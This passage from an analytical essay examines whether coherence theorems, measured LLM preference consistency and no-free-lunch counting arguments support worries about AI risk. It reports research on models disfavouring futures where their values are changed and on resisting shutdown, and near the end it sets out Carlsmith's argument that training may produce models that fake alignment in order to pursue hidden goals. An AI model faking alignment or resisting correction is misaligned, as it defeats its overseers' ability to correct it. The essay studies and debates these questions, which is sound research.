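| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other toppings.

Suppose John and David are offered anchovy on 40 evenings when they have mushroom, and pepperoni on 20 other evenings when they have anchovy. If both use their vetoes, they never switch. Now suppose John agrees to give up his veto half the time and David agrees to give up his completely. On about 20 evenings they switch from mushroom to anchovy, so John loses 20 units of utility in total and David gains 40. On 20 evenings they switch from anchovy to pepperoni, so John gains 40 and David loses 20. They have anchovy as often as before, with 20 more evenings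 of pepperoni and 20 fewer of mushroom, and each is 20 units better off.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that something similar is possible whenever a system prefers one state to another and can't compare either with a third. The right probabilities exist because the frequency of the third state rises continuously with one of these probabilities and falls continuously with the other. A system with such preferences would therefore gain by committing to more complete ones, and it would stop gaining only when some utility function described its preferences. They present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. For instance, John and David might disagree about which offers are likely. They are also oddly short-sighted, since they plan ahead when they write the contract but not when they trade.

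Thornley replies that if the pair could foresee the pepperoni, they could accept anchovy without any contract and swap it later. A forward-looking agent with incomplete preferences can therefore get the same improvement by choosing its trades well. An agent that can't look ahead won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason of its own to change. Sami Petersen later formalised the claim that agents with incomplete preferences can always avoid dominated strategies.

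Wentworth and Lorell had anticipated part of this. They suggested that the foresight might belong to a designer, or to gradient descent, which shapes the preferences before a short-sighted system starts trading. This is the version that matters for neural networks, and Thornley accepts that training might work this way. But he adds that completing the preferences only helps if some losses are more common than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p and otherwise B. In half of all cases, choosing B would have led to an improved A, and in the other half, choosing A would have led to an improved B. The agent misses the improvement with probability

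0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is, so training it to always choose A gains nothing. If the proportions were 60% and 40%, always choosing B would reduce the chance of a miss to 40%. How strongly training favours complete preferences therefore depends on which offers the training tasks contain.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Thornley thinks the argument fails to show that advanced agents will maximise expected utility. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised almost the opposite worry in 2018, that we would learn nothing from this conclusion even if it were true.

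Take any policy at all, and let h be everything that has happened so far. Define a utility function by

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy collects 1 at every step and no other policy does better, so it maximises U. The same construction applies to a robot that twitches at random. It also applies to the agent with the three fruits, which might like quinces at noon, pears at one o'clock and apples at two. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been exploited by a money pump.

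Shah still thought that advanced AI could be dangerous. He thought that people, for their own reasons, might well build systems that pursue goals, and that reinforcement learning might produce them. He argued that the danger comes from these further facts. Predicting that a system will gather resources or resist shutdown requires assuming that it cares about certain features of the world rather than the exact sequence of its own movements.

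Yudkowsky replied that this misses how the argument works in practice. He said reinforcement learning grades later outcomes, so it would eliminate a preference for running around in circles. That is plausible, but it supports Shah's point, because the argument now depends on a premise about training. A commenter who shares much of Yudkowsky's concern made the same point, saying that the argument must first show that outcomes are what the AI cares about, and that reinforcement learning may well supply that step.

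Shah's and Thornley's objections are compatible because they apply to different descriptions of outcomes. If an outcome is a whole history, then "the album, after giving up the egg and the dollar" differs from "the album", and even Thornley's agent maximises some utility function as long as it always does the same thing in the same circumstances. If outcomes are things like eggs and albums, maximisation restricts what an agent can do, but an agent can violate that restriction without losing anything. Defenders of coherence arguments need to describe outcomes coarsely enough for the conclusion to predict something, and then give a reason to expect agents to be coherent under that description.

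### Pressure without proof

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks that people have drawn too much from it. Every behaviour is consistent with maximising something, but that doesn't make every behaviour equally likely. An agent may also be in conflict with itself even if we can describe its behaviour as maximising something. Grace compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees.

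Grace's more realistic case is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. One can invent a utility function that ranks this sequence first, but if the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change. The people who built it also have a reason to change it, and a competitor whose assistant doesn't waste money has an advantage.

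Grace thinks the most likely repair changes the system only slightly. An agent that sometimes trades one red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to come to value that exact series of trades. Because it then wastes less, it will pursue its goals more effectively. Grace infers that coherence pushes systems at least weakly towards the kind of behaviour that worries people.

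This seems right within the limits Grace sets. Humans have been under the same pressure for hundreds of thousands of years and still violate independence in well-known experiments. An AI Impacts page, also by Grace, lists what must be true before the pressure leads an agent to change itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to bother with. It must also treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, rather than accept it because each trade was good. Thornley's rule raises a further difficulty for the step from repair to maximisation. The gym assistant could stop the waste by refusing any membership worse than one it had already passed up, without ever settling how much a morning class is worth.

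### Whether exploitation is worth avoiding

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the remaining premises and is more optimistic than Thornley about completeness. Bales is interested in modelling how AI behaves, not in whether it really decides by maximising, and suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for that purpose. Continuity is more of a problem, because nobody has a money pump for it. An agent that violates continuity might regard some outcome as so terrible that it will accept no risk of it, however small. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, and also a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. This may look foolish, but the agent lowers its risk in return for the penny, so it isn't guaranteed a loss.

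Bales also doubts that advanced systems will avoid exploitation in general. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the same cycle as in the fruit example. Boards survive despite this, presumably because few people can exploit them or because voting has other advantages.

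An agent gains nothing from being immune to trades that no one will offer. Fraudsters and better-informed investors can also take its money even if its preferences have no flaw, so a developer might do better to teach it about finance. Checking all of one's preferences against each other is computationally intractable if one describes the world in enough detail. Bales concludes that the pressure will probably push AI systems some way towards maximising expected utility, mostly in situations that they often encounter or where someone is likely to exploit them. To predict anything from this, one would still need to know roughly what utility function they have, and Bales suggests that knowing this might tell us more than the theorem does.

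### What training has to do

Applying the argument to a neural network requires three additional assumptions. One is that training punishes exploitable choices. Pretraining mostly does not, because people contradict each other and themselves, and a model gets a lower loss by reproducing those contradictions when it predicts their text. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is more likely to punish such choices, since an agent that buys a service, cancels it and buys it again may run out of budget and fail. But it only discourages waste that lowers the score.

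The argument also requires training to punish inconsistency across the choices the theorem covers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to every lottery over every outcome, but training samples only a tiny fraction of those lotteries. An agent could learn to manage a cloud budget without making cyclic choices and still have no settled preferences about its own shutdown, because no training task penalised inconsistency there. A separate, reasonable argument is that the reward function already ranks all answers with a single number, so training pushes towards maximising that number. This argument doesn't rely on money pumps, and it brings back the question of whether the reward becomes the network's goal.

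The last assumption is that a network which stops making exploitable choices does so by becoming a maximiser. It might instead learn to remember what it has turned down, to refuse most trades, or to ask the user before reversing a purchase. Some designs favour Thornley's rule more than others, because it requires a record of past offers, which a system that starts every session afresh would lack. Researchers can't settle this by measuring how consistent a model's choices are if every question stands alone. They would need to present the same two options with and without an earlier refusal. A maximiser with fixed preferences over the goods themselves would choose the same way both times, while an agent following Thornley's rule might take the egg without the earlier refusal but would always keep the album after it.

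## How consistent language models' preferences are

Researchers have begun to test how close language models come to maximising expected utility, mostly by asking them thousands of questions about which of two things they would prefer. The answers are evidence for or against one of the bridge assumptions, that observed behaviour reveals a single stable set of preferences.

### From repeated choices to a utility score

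For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which outcome it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to favour one letter.

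This gives a frequency for each pair. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome x as a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The predicted chance that the language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the prediction is 76%. The researchers tested the fit on pairs they had held back. High accuracy there means that a score for each outcome can predict choices that played no part in the fitting.

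Across 23 models, this accuracy rose with scale. Mazeika and colleagues also estimated how often a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate fell below 1% for the largest models, whereas choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of cases. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes.

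Consistency of this kind does not require values. A program that always chose the longer description would never produce a cycle, and a fitted score would predict its choices perfectly. The content of the choices is more interesting. GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models tended to choose against outcomes that gave AI coercive power, but they also tended to choose against futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues add that this does not show that present models resist changes to their values.

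The forced choice also makes it hard to test completeness, because the model has to pick something. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as indifference, and averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities more accurate. But the pattern could also reflect one of Thornley's preferential gaps. An indifferent model would choose the money if the sum rose slightly, say to $3,100, whereas a model with a gap might still have no preference. The three sums in the example are too far apart to test this.

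### When the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities remained consistent when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, changed the option labels or inserted long stretches of unrelated code. However, all these versions still used a forced choice.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. This shows that a ranking found in one format may not appear in another, but it does not quite refute the earlier finding. The exchange rates came from choices between different numbers of lives, where a tie is not the obvious answer, and GPT-4o may have learned to call lives equal whenever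 the format allows it.

Khan and colleagues found similar instability in five models. Reversing the order of the options in a survey question, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the models' responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In a mock hiring task, the models' preferences among cover letters depended partly on whether the prompt told the model it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

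Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested Mazeika's conclusion more directly. They built 100 "value ladders" from outcomes in the original set, each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from least to most desirable. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so it should never choose the ladder's statement less often as the statement improves.

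On average, only 59.5% of the seven-point curves passed, though the models put two versions from the same ladder in the right order 97.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1% with reasoning switched on. Scale did not reliably help:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

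The test is strict because a single dip fails the whole curve. If the six steps failed independently, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean a dip at about one step in twelve. A model can also pass without responding to the improvements, by always rejecting the ladder's statement, and Opus 4.6's average curves were notably flat. So the results are closer to Mazeika's than they look. The models mostly favour better outcomes, but their choices reverse often enough that one cannot safely infer a particular choice from its neighbours. Reversals were most common in statements about religion and personal freedom, on which people also disagree. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found something similar with moral dilemmas. A single ranking of principles fitted 36 of 60 sets of choices, but the models followed it decisively in only 8.

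### Representation theorems as tests

Studies like these leave open how much inconsistency is compatible with having a utility function. A representation theorem answers this exactly by giving conditions that hold if and only if some utility function, or some set of probabilities, fits the behaviour. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is an example, but its axioms cover every possible lottery, so no finite list of answers could confirm them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing models with theorems about finite data instead.

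| Theorem | Task for the model | Condition to check | What passing establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Finetti | Give probabilities for related events | No set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss | One probability distribution fits all the answers |
| Afriat | Spend a budget at various prices | Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference | Some utility function fits all the purchases |
| Echenique and Saito | Divide money among possible events at various prices | Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility | One set of probabilities and one utility function jointly fit |

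Suppose a model has $5 to spend on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and it buys one apple and two pears. It could have bought two apples and one pear for $4, so it seems to prefer the first basket. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and it buys two apples and one pear, although the first basket would now cost $4. If more fruit is always better, no utility function fits both purchases. Economists measure the size of such a violation by shrinking the budgets until the contradiction disappears. Here that happens at 80% of the budget, so the model's efficiency score is 0.8. A score of 1 means there is no violation, apart from some exact ties.

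These tests can be run without knowing the right answers, and a model that passes cannot fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same data. Andrews suggests that developers could also penalise violations during training. *Revealed Rationality* reviews earlier experiments on models but contains no new ones. In one study, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on the budget test, better than people in comparable experiments, but the test used only two goods and few budgets, so it was not very demanding. Another study found that telling a model to act as an expert in some field made its purchases less consistent. Nobody appears to have tried the third test on a language model. Andrews also warns that a model could pass all three tests and still have terrible values.

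### Whether a next-word predictor can be coherent

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that these inconsistencies are built into language models. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, starts from the difference between estimating a probability and predicting which statement about a probability will come next in a text. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and a model's output probabilities reflect three hypotheses about how likely they are:

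| Weight of the hypothesis | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the software always outputs the most probable answer, the model will give 30% for A and 40% for B, but only 30% for "A or B", because two hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.6 give that number. Someone could sell it $100 bets on A and on B for $30 and $40, buy a $100 bet on "A or B" from it for $30, and make $40 whatever happened. By Andrews' measure, that is a guaranteed profit of about 13 cents per dollar staked. A person with the same uncertainty would average the hypotheses and give 21%, 25% and 46%, which add up.

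If a language model gives the most probable answer to each question, its answers amount to a majority vote among the rankings to which it assigns high probability, so its preferences can form a cycle, as a company board's can. Choosing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities is worse, because the model may then give different answers when asked the same question twice.

Goldstein's argument assumes that the model's probabilities for related questions are consistent with each other, and that the model stays uncertain about which number to write. The second assumption is doubtful, because a network could compute the average internally and then put nearly all its output probability on "21%". Goldstein replies that training discourages extreme predictions, and that texts about likelihood vary as much as other texts. This is plausible for a model that has only been pretrained and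 whose training data includes many people's conflicting forecasts. But pretraining also rewards near-certainty when the text determines what comes next, as after "2 + 2 =".

Goldstein dismisses fine-tuning in a footnote, which seems to be a mistake. After reinforcement learning, the output probabilities no longer have to match those of any body of text. If accurate forecasts earn higher scores, training makes the averaged answer more probable, and nothing in the architecture stops its probability from approaching 1. Andrews cites an experiment in which training on forecasting results reduced exploitable inconsistencies, even though nobody had trained for consistency. Goldstein's argument therefore identifies a tendency of pure text predictors, but it does not establish a limit on what networks that write one token at a time can do.

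Reasoning before answering can also help, because a model that writes out the three hypotheses can then average them. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models complied more when they reasoned first. But in the ladder experiment, switching on reasoning lowered one model's pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

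Newer models also fail some tests of probability much more than others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the rule, in English, that two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone. But all five models in the comparison had violation rates of 28% to 33% for the rule that estimates must keep moving in one direction as some factor gets stronger. These results suggest that consistency depends heavily on training and the type of question.

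### Which agent the theorems describe

Goldstein accepts that a model may be coherent within one conversation, where it can read its earlier answers and make the next one consistent with them. The coherence theorems are about "an agent", and it is not obvious what counts as the agent with a language model. It could be the weights (the trained parameters that all conversations with a model share), a single conversation, a character that the prompt calls up, or a whole system with memory and tools.

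Most of the experiments above use a fresh session for each question, so they measure whether the weights produce consistent answers across sessions. A single conversation, by contrast, contains the record of past offers that Thornley's rule requires.

The same weights can produce characters with very different preferences. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those of Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. Tak and colleagues told a small Qwen3 model to act frightened or angry. With a neutral prompt, it gambled almost exactly when the expected winnings exceeded the sure payment. When told to be frightened, it hardly ever gambled, and when told to be angry, it accepted some gambles that were worse on average than the sure payment. The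 emotional prompts changed its choices much more than they reduced its compliance with the axioms. Andrews therefore recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions. A utility function fitted to a chatbot's usual character may be a poor guide to the preferences of other characters the same weights can produce.

In a money pump, the relevant agent is whatever bears the losses. If a model recommends opposite purchases to two customers in separate sessions, no one has made a cycle of trades. If both sessions spend the same company's budget, the company may lose money, but it can fix this by giving the sessions a shared record, without changing the weights. Training also does not select against a contradiction between two sessions if no score depends on it. Inconsistent answers across sessions are therefore weak evidence that a long-running agent would be exploitable. Consistent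 answers are also weak evidence that such an agent would pursue one goal.

### From stated choices to action

Consistent preferences don't necessarily guide behavior. To test whether models use their fitted utilities, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, though the test covered only their answers to questions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes the principles that models state in general terms from their choices in concrete scenarios, and predicts that the two will diverge because models learn from text by people whose own words and choices diverge.

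*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they picked, so their choices had consequences. The models had similar preferences among questions and occupational tasks, and they chose the short version more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative. These preferences therefore affect what models choose to do, not only what they say they prefer. But a model can prefer a short task without having a goal that would make money or survival useful. A model's stated reasons can also be a poor guide to its choice. In one example that Tak and colleagues print, Qwen3 had to choose between $20 and $30, with no emotional prompt. Its written reasoning went back and forth and ended with the decision to answer "indifferent", because an AI cannot receive money, but it then chose the $30.

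Pursuing a goal over many steps also requires not drifting off course. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and dividing their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are entirely random scores 1.

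Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice safety questions. Task difficulty does not fully explain this rise, because even on the same science question or programming task, errors were more random in longer attempts than in shorter ones, with similar accuracy. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimisation program step by step. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably.

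Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour becomes more reliable. A model with a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4 scores 0.4. A better model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3 scores 0.75, even though its answers vary less. Developers can also reduce the variance. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. An agent can't average actions that have already changed the world, but it can check its work before acting.

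Random mistakes are also compatible with a stable goal, just as a weak chess player can lose in a different way every game while trying to win each one. The tasks on which bias could be measured had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none of these tasks had a seriously mistaken training objective. They point out that if developers did reward the wrong thing, more capable models would make fewer random mistakes and follow the training objective more closely, so the remaining error would come mostly from the objective itself.

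## No-free-lunch theorems and arguments from counting functions

A huge number of functions fit any finite set of training examples but disagree everywhere else. A trained network computes one of these functions, and its behaviour in new situations depends on which one. No-free-lunch theorems imply that no way of choosing among them is better than any other on average. Counting arguments go further and imply that training will probably produce a function with whatever property most of the candidates have. The conclusion of one such argument is that advanced AI systems will probably pretend to be aligned. All these arguments depend on the same bridge assumption, that training picks functions or goals with the probabilities that the theorem's measure assigns them.

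### Three bowls of oatmeal

David Wolpert proved the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in the 1990s. It concerns supervised learning, in which a learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and has to label the rest. (Similar theorems exist for optimisation and for inferring a person's preferences from behaviour.) *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal that may or may not be tasty.

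A small version has three bowls, one hot, one warm and one cold. Each is either tasty or not, so there are 2³ = 8 possible labellings. The learner tastes the hot and warm bowls and has to predict whether the cold one is tasty. Suppose both were tasty. Two labellings are still possible, one in which the cold bowl is tasty and one in which it isn't. Whether the learner expects the cold bowl to be like the other two or the opposite, it is right in exactly one of these labellings. The same is true for the other three possible results of the tasting, so every learner is right in four of the eight cases. Its average accuracy is one half, even if it ignores the tasting.

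Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version for any finite set of inputs X and labels Y. If all labellings f are equally probable, the expected share of mistakes on unseen inputs is (|Y| − 1)/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of labels. With ten labels, every learner gets 90% of them wrong. The proof rests on one observation. For any unseen input x and any label y,

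P(f(x) = y | labels seen in training) = P(f(x) = y) = 1/|Y|

Weighting all labellings equally is equivalent to choosing each label independently and uniformly at random, so the labels already seen carry no information about the others. Wolpert's own theorem also allows the same input to have different labels on different occasions. It counts only mistakes on inputs outside the training set, since any learner could memorise the training labels.

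Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, for example, is a standard procedure that tries several methods on held-back data and keeps the one that does best. Under the theorem, it does no better on average than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that does worst.

### What the uniform average assumes

The conclusion depends entirely on weighting all labellings equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this weighting can be seen as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for a thousand years. If every sequence of sky colours is equally probable, the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

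Lattimore and Hutter then try a different weighting, the Solomonoff prior, in which a program that is ℓ bits long contributes a weight of 2^(−ℓ) to whatever it outputs. Labellings that a short program can produce therefore get much more weight than those that need a long one. They prove that some learner then makes mistakes less than half the time, although they call this result "extremely weak". They also note that some unequal weightings have symmetries that still make all learners equally good. Whether one learner beats another therefore depends on which problems the world contains, and the theorem gives no information about that.

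### Simple data and simple functions

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, studied both the data and the networks using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Almost all strings are complex in this sense. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of the strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits, so fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. A uniform average over labellings is therefore almost entirely over labellings with no pattern.

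Real labels are different because a trained classifier can often be used to compress them. A yes/no label normally takes one bit to store. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, a suitable code needs only log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. Storing 10,000 such labels then takes about 1,520 bits plus a description of the classifier. Goldblum and colleagues used compressed neural networks in this way to shorten the labels of most of their tables, and of two standard image collections, by far more than chance could explain.

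They then tested whether language models are biased towards simple sequences. They generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i increases. They measured a sequence's complexity by the size of the smallest formula that produces it. The probability that GPT-3 models gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller models did.

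GPT-3 could have learned this from text, so Goldblum and colleagues repeated the test on untrained GPT-2 models with random parameters. Even these models produced simple repeating patterns exponentially more often than complex ones. In a further test with 100,000 sequences of 100 tokens, their output was on average simpler than random strings. Pretrained models had a stronger bias toward simplicity.

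These results explain why Wolpert's theorem matters so little in practice. Networks start out biased towards simple functions, and many real problems have simple structure. But the results don't show that a network will learn the particular simple function its developers intended. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" was about as simple as "get the coin", and the agent learned to go to the end instead of getting the coin.

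### How much bias is enough

A mild bias towards simplicity would not be enough, because complex functions so greatly outnumber simple ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* (2025), measured this in a case small enough to analyse. Their inputs are seven-bit strings, so there are 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways to label each one yes or no. They trained networks on 64 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random would do no better than guessing on the test half.

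The researchers drew random initial parameters for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They could weaken the network's bias by drawing the parameters from a wider distribution. With the narrow distribution, the probability of a given function of complexity K was roughly proportional to 2^(−K), but the number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K. These effects cancel, so the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complex one.

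With the wide distribution, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions. If the probability of each function fell only as 2^(−K/2), the total probability at complexity K would rise as 2^(K/2), because the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K. Functions of complexity 100 would then together be about a trillion times as probable as those of complexity 20. After training, the network with the weaker bias did much worse on simple targets. Both networks did badly on very complex targets, and averaged over all possible targets they would do equally well, as Wolpert's theorem requires.

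This experiment is good evidence that the bias causes the generalisation, because the researchers changed the bias and the generalisation changed with it. Earlier work had mostly shown that the two occur together. But the networks are tiny, and labelling strings of seven digits is very different from learning to write code.

### Learners whose bias comes from the user

Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer another defence of learning theory. Wolpert's theorem treats a learner as a fixed rule that turns data into predictions, but many standard methods also need a model, which is a set of functions that the user considers worth trying. Empirical risk minimisation, for example, picks the function in this set that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Under suitable conditions, this function will do nearly as well on new data as the best one in the set. Picking the function that makes the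 most mistakes has no such guarantee. One method can therefore be better than another relative to every model a user might supply, and the user is responsible for supplying a good one.

This justification is harder to use for a large neural network. The developers choose the architecture, initial parameters, data and training method, which together determine the bias. But nobody writes down the resulting set of plausible functions, and nobody could inspect it for harmful ones.

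The no-free-lunch results still show that a learner that does well must have a bias that suits the problems it faces, and that the training data alone can't supply that bias. Another version of the theorem, which doesn't need the uniform average, shows that for every learner there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does perfectly. So passing every test on the training data never logically guarantees good behaviour elsewhere. But these theorems apply equally to all learners, so we can't use them to determine which bias a given network has, or whether that bias favours honest or dishonest models.

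### When a missing guarantee became a forecast

Researchers have misapplied a theorem about learning before, in a case where experiments later settled the matter. Capacity bounds limit how much worse a function can do on new data than on its training data, if both come from the same source. The simplest bound covers a learner that chooses from H functions using n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these functions satisfies

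error on new data ≤ training error + √[(ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Suppose someone tests 100 million models on 20,000 examples and keeps the best. With δ = 0.01, the last term is about 0.024, so that model's true error is at most 2.4 percentage points higher than its test error. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, trained on 50,000 examples, H is 2^(32,000,000) and the last term is about 14.9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is still true but doesn't limit the network's true error.

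Many researchers read this lack of a guarantee as a prediction that large networks would overfit, memorising the training examples and failing on new ones. A popular 2006 textbook illustrated this with polynomials. Infinitely many high-degree polynomials pass through any ten points, and almost all of them swing wildly between those points.

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image networks on pictures whose labels they had replaced with random ones, and the networks fitted these labels perfectly. Networks of the same kind still generalised well when trained on the real labels. A bound that depends only on which functions a network can represent cannot explain this, because it would also have to hold for the random labels, where accuracy on new pictures is no better than chance. The old bounds allowed for overfitting in big networks but never implied it.

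A better bound replaces ln H with ln(1/P(h)), where h is the function the learner picked and P(h) is the weight assigned to it before seeing the data. If that weight is 2^(−1000), then 50,000 examples limit the gap to about 8 percentage points, however many other functions the network could have represented. Goldblum and colleagues applied a bound like this to vision networks trained on tables about advertising clicks, airline delays and other subjects. They turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Vision networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. Neighbouring columns in such tables are not, but the networks still generalised well, and the bound accounted for most of their performance.

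### Generalisation theory in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much of this remains to be explained. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses simple linear models to reproduce the supposedly strange behaviour, including benign overfitting, in which a model fits noise in its training data and still predicts well. It explains this behaviour by a soft inductive bias, meaning that a learner can represent almost anything but favours some solutions, so on this view researchers never needed to rethink generalisation.

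In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call current understanding "primitive" and note that theory plays little part in the daily work of training networks. But they expect a theory to emerge that resembles physics. It would predict averages, such as how error falls with scale, and mostly give up on worst-case guarantees. They hope it will eventually provide rigorous foundations for AI safety. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of the field, finds several partial theories with different assumptions and no single theorem that unites them.

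Even a good theory of average error would be insufficient for alignment, because two models can make the same number of mistakes on every available test for quite different reasons. Alignment researchers want to know which of those models training will produce.

### The counting argument for scheming

The worst case of this kind is scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned during training in order to protect other goals and pursue them later. In a 2023 report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined the arguments for expecting scheming, one of which is based on counting goals. To earn high reward, a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal, close to what training rewards. A schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the current training episode, since any such goal gives it a reason to behave well now and gain power later. On this argument, more schemers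 than non-schemers would earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and puts more weight on a hazy one, which is that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward. Without some reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith admits that this argument is not especially principled.

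Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024). A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. More networks therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect training to produce one that overfits.

Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums is

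19,999^(100,000,000) ≈ 10^(430,100,828)

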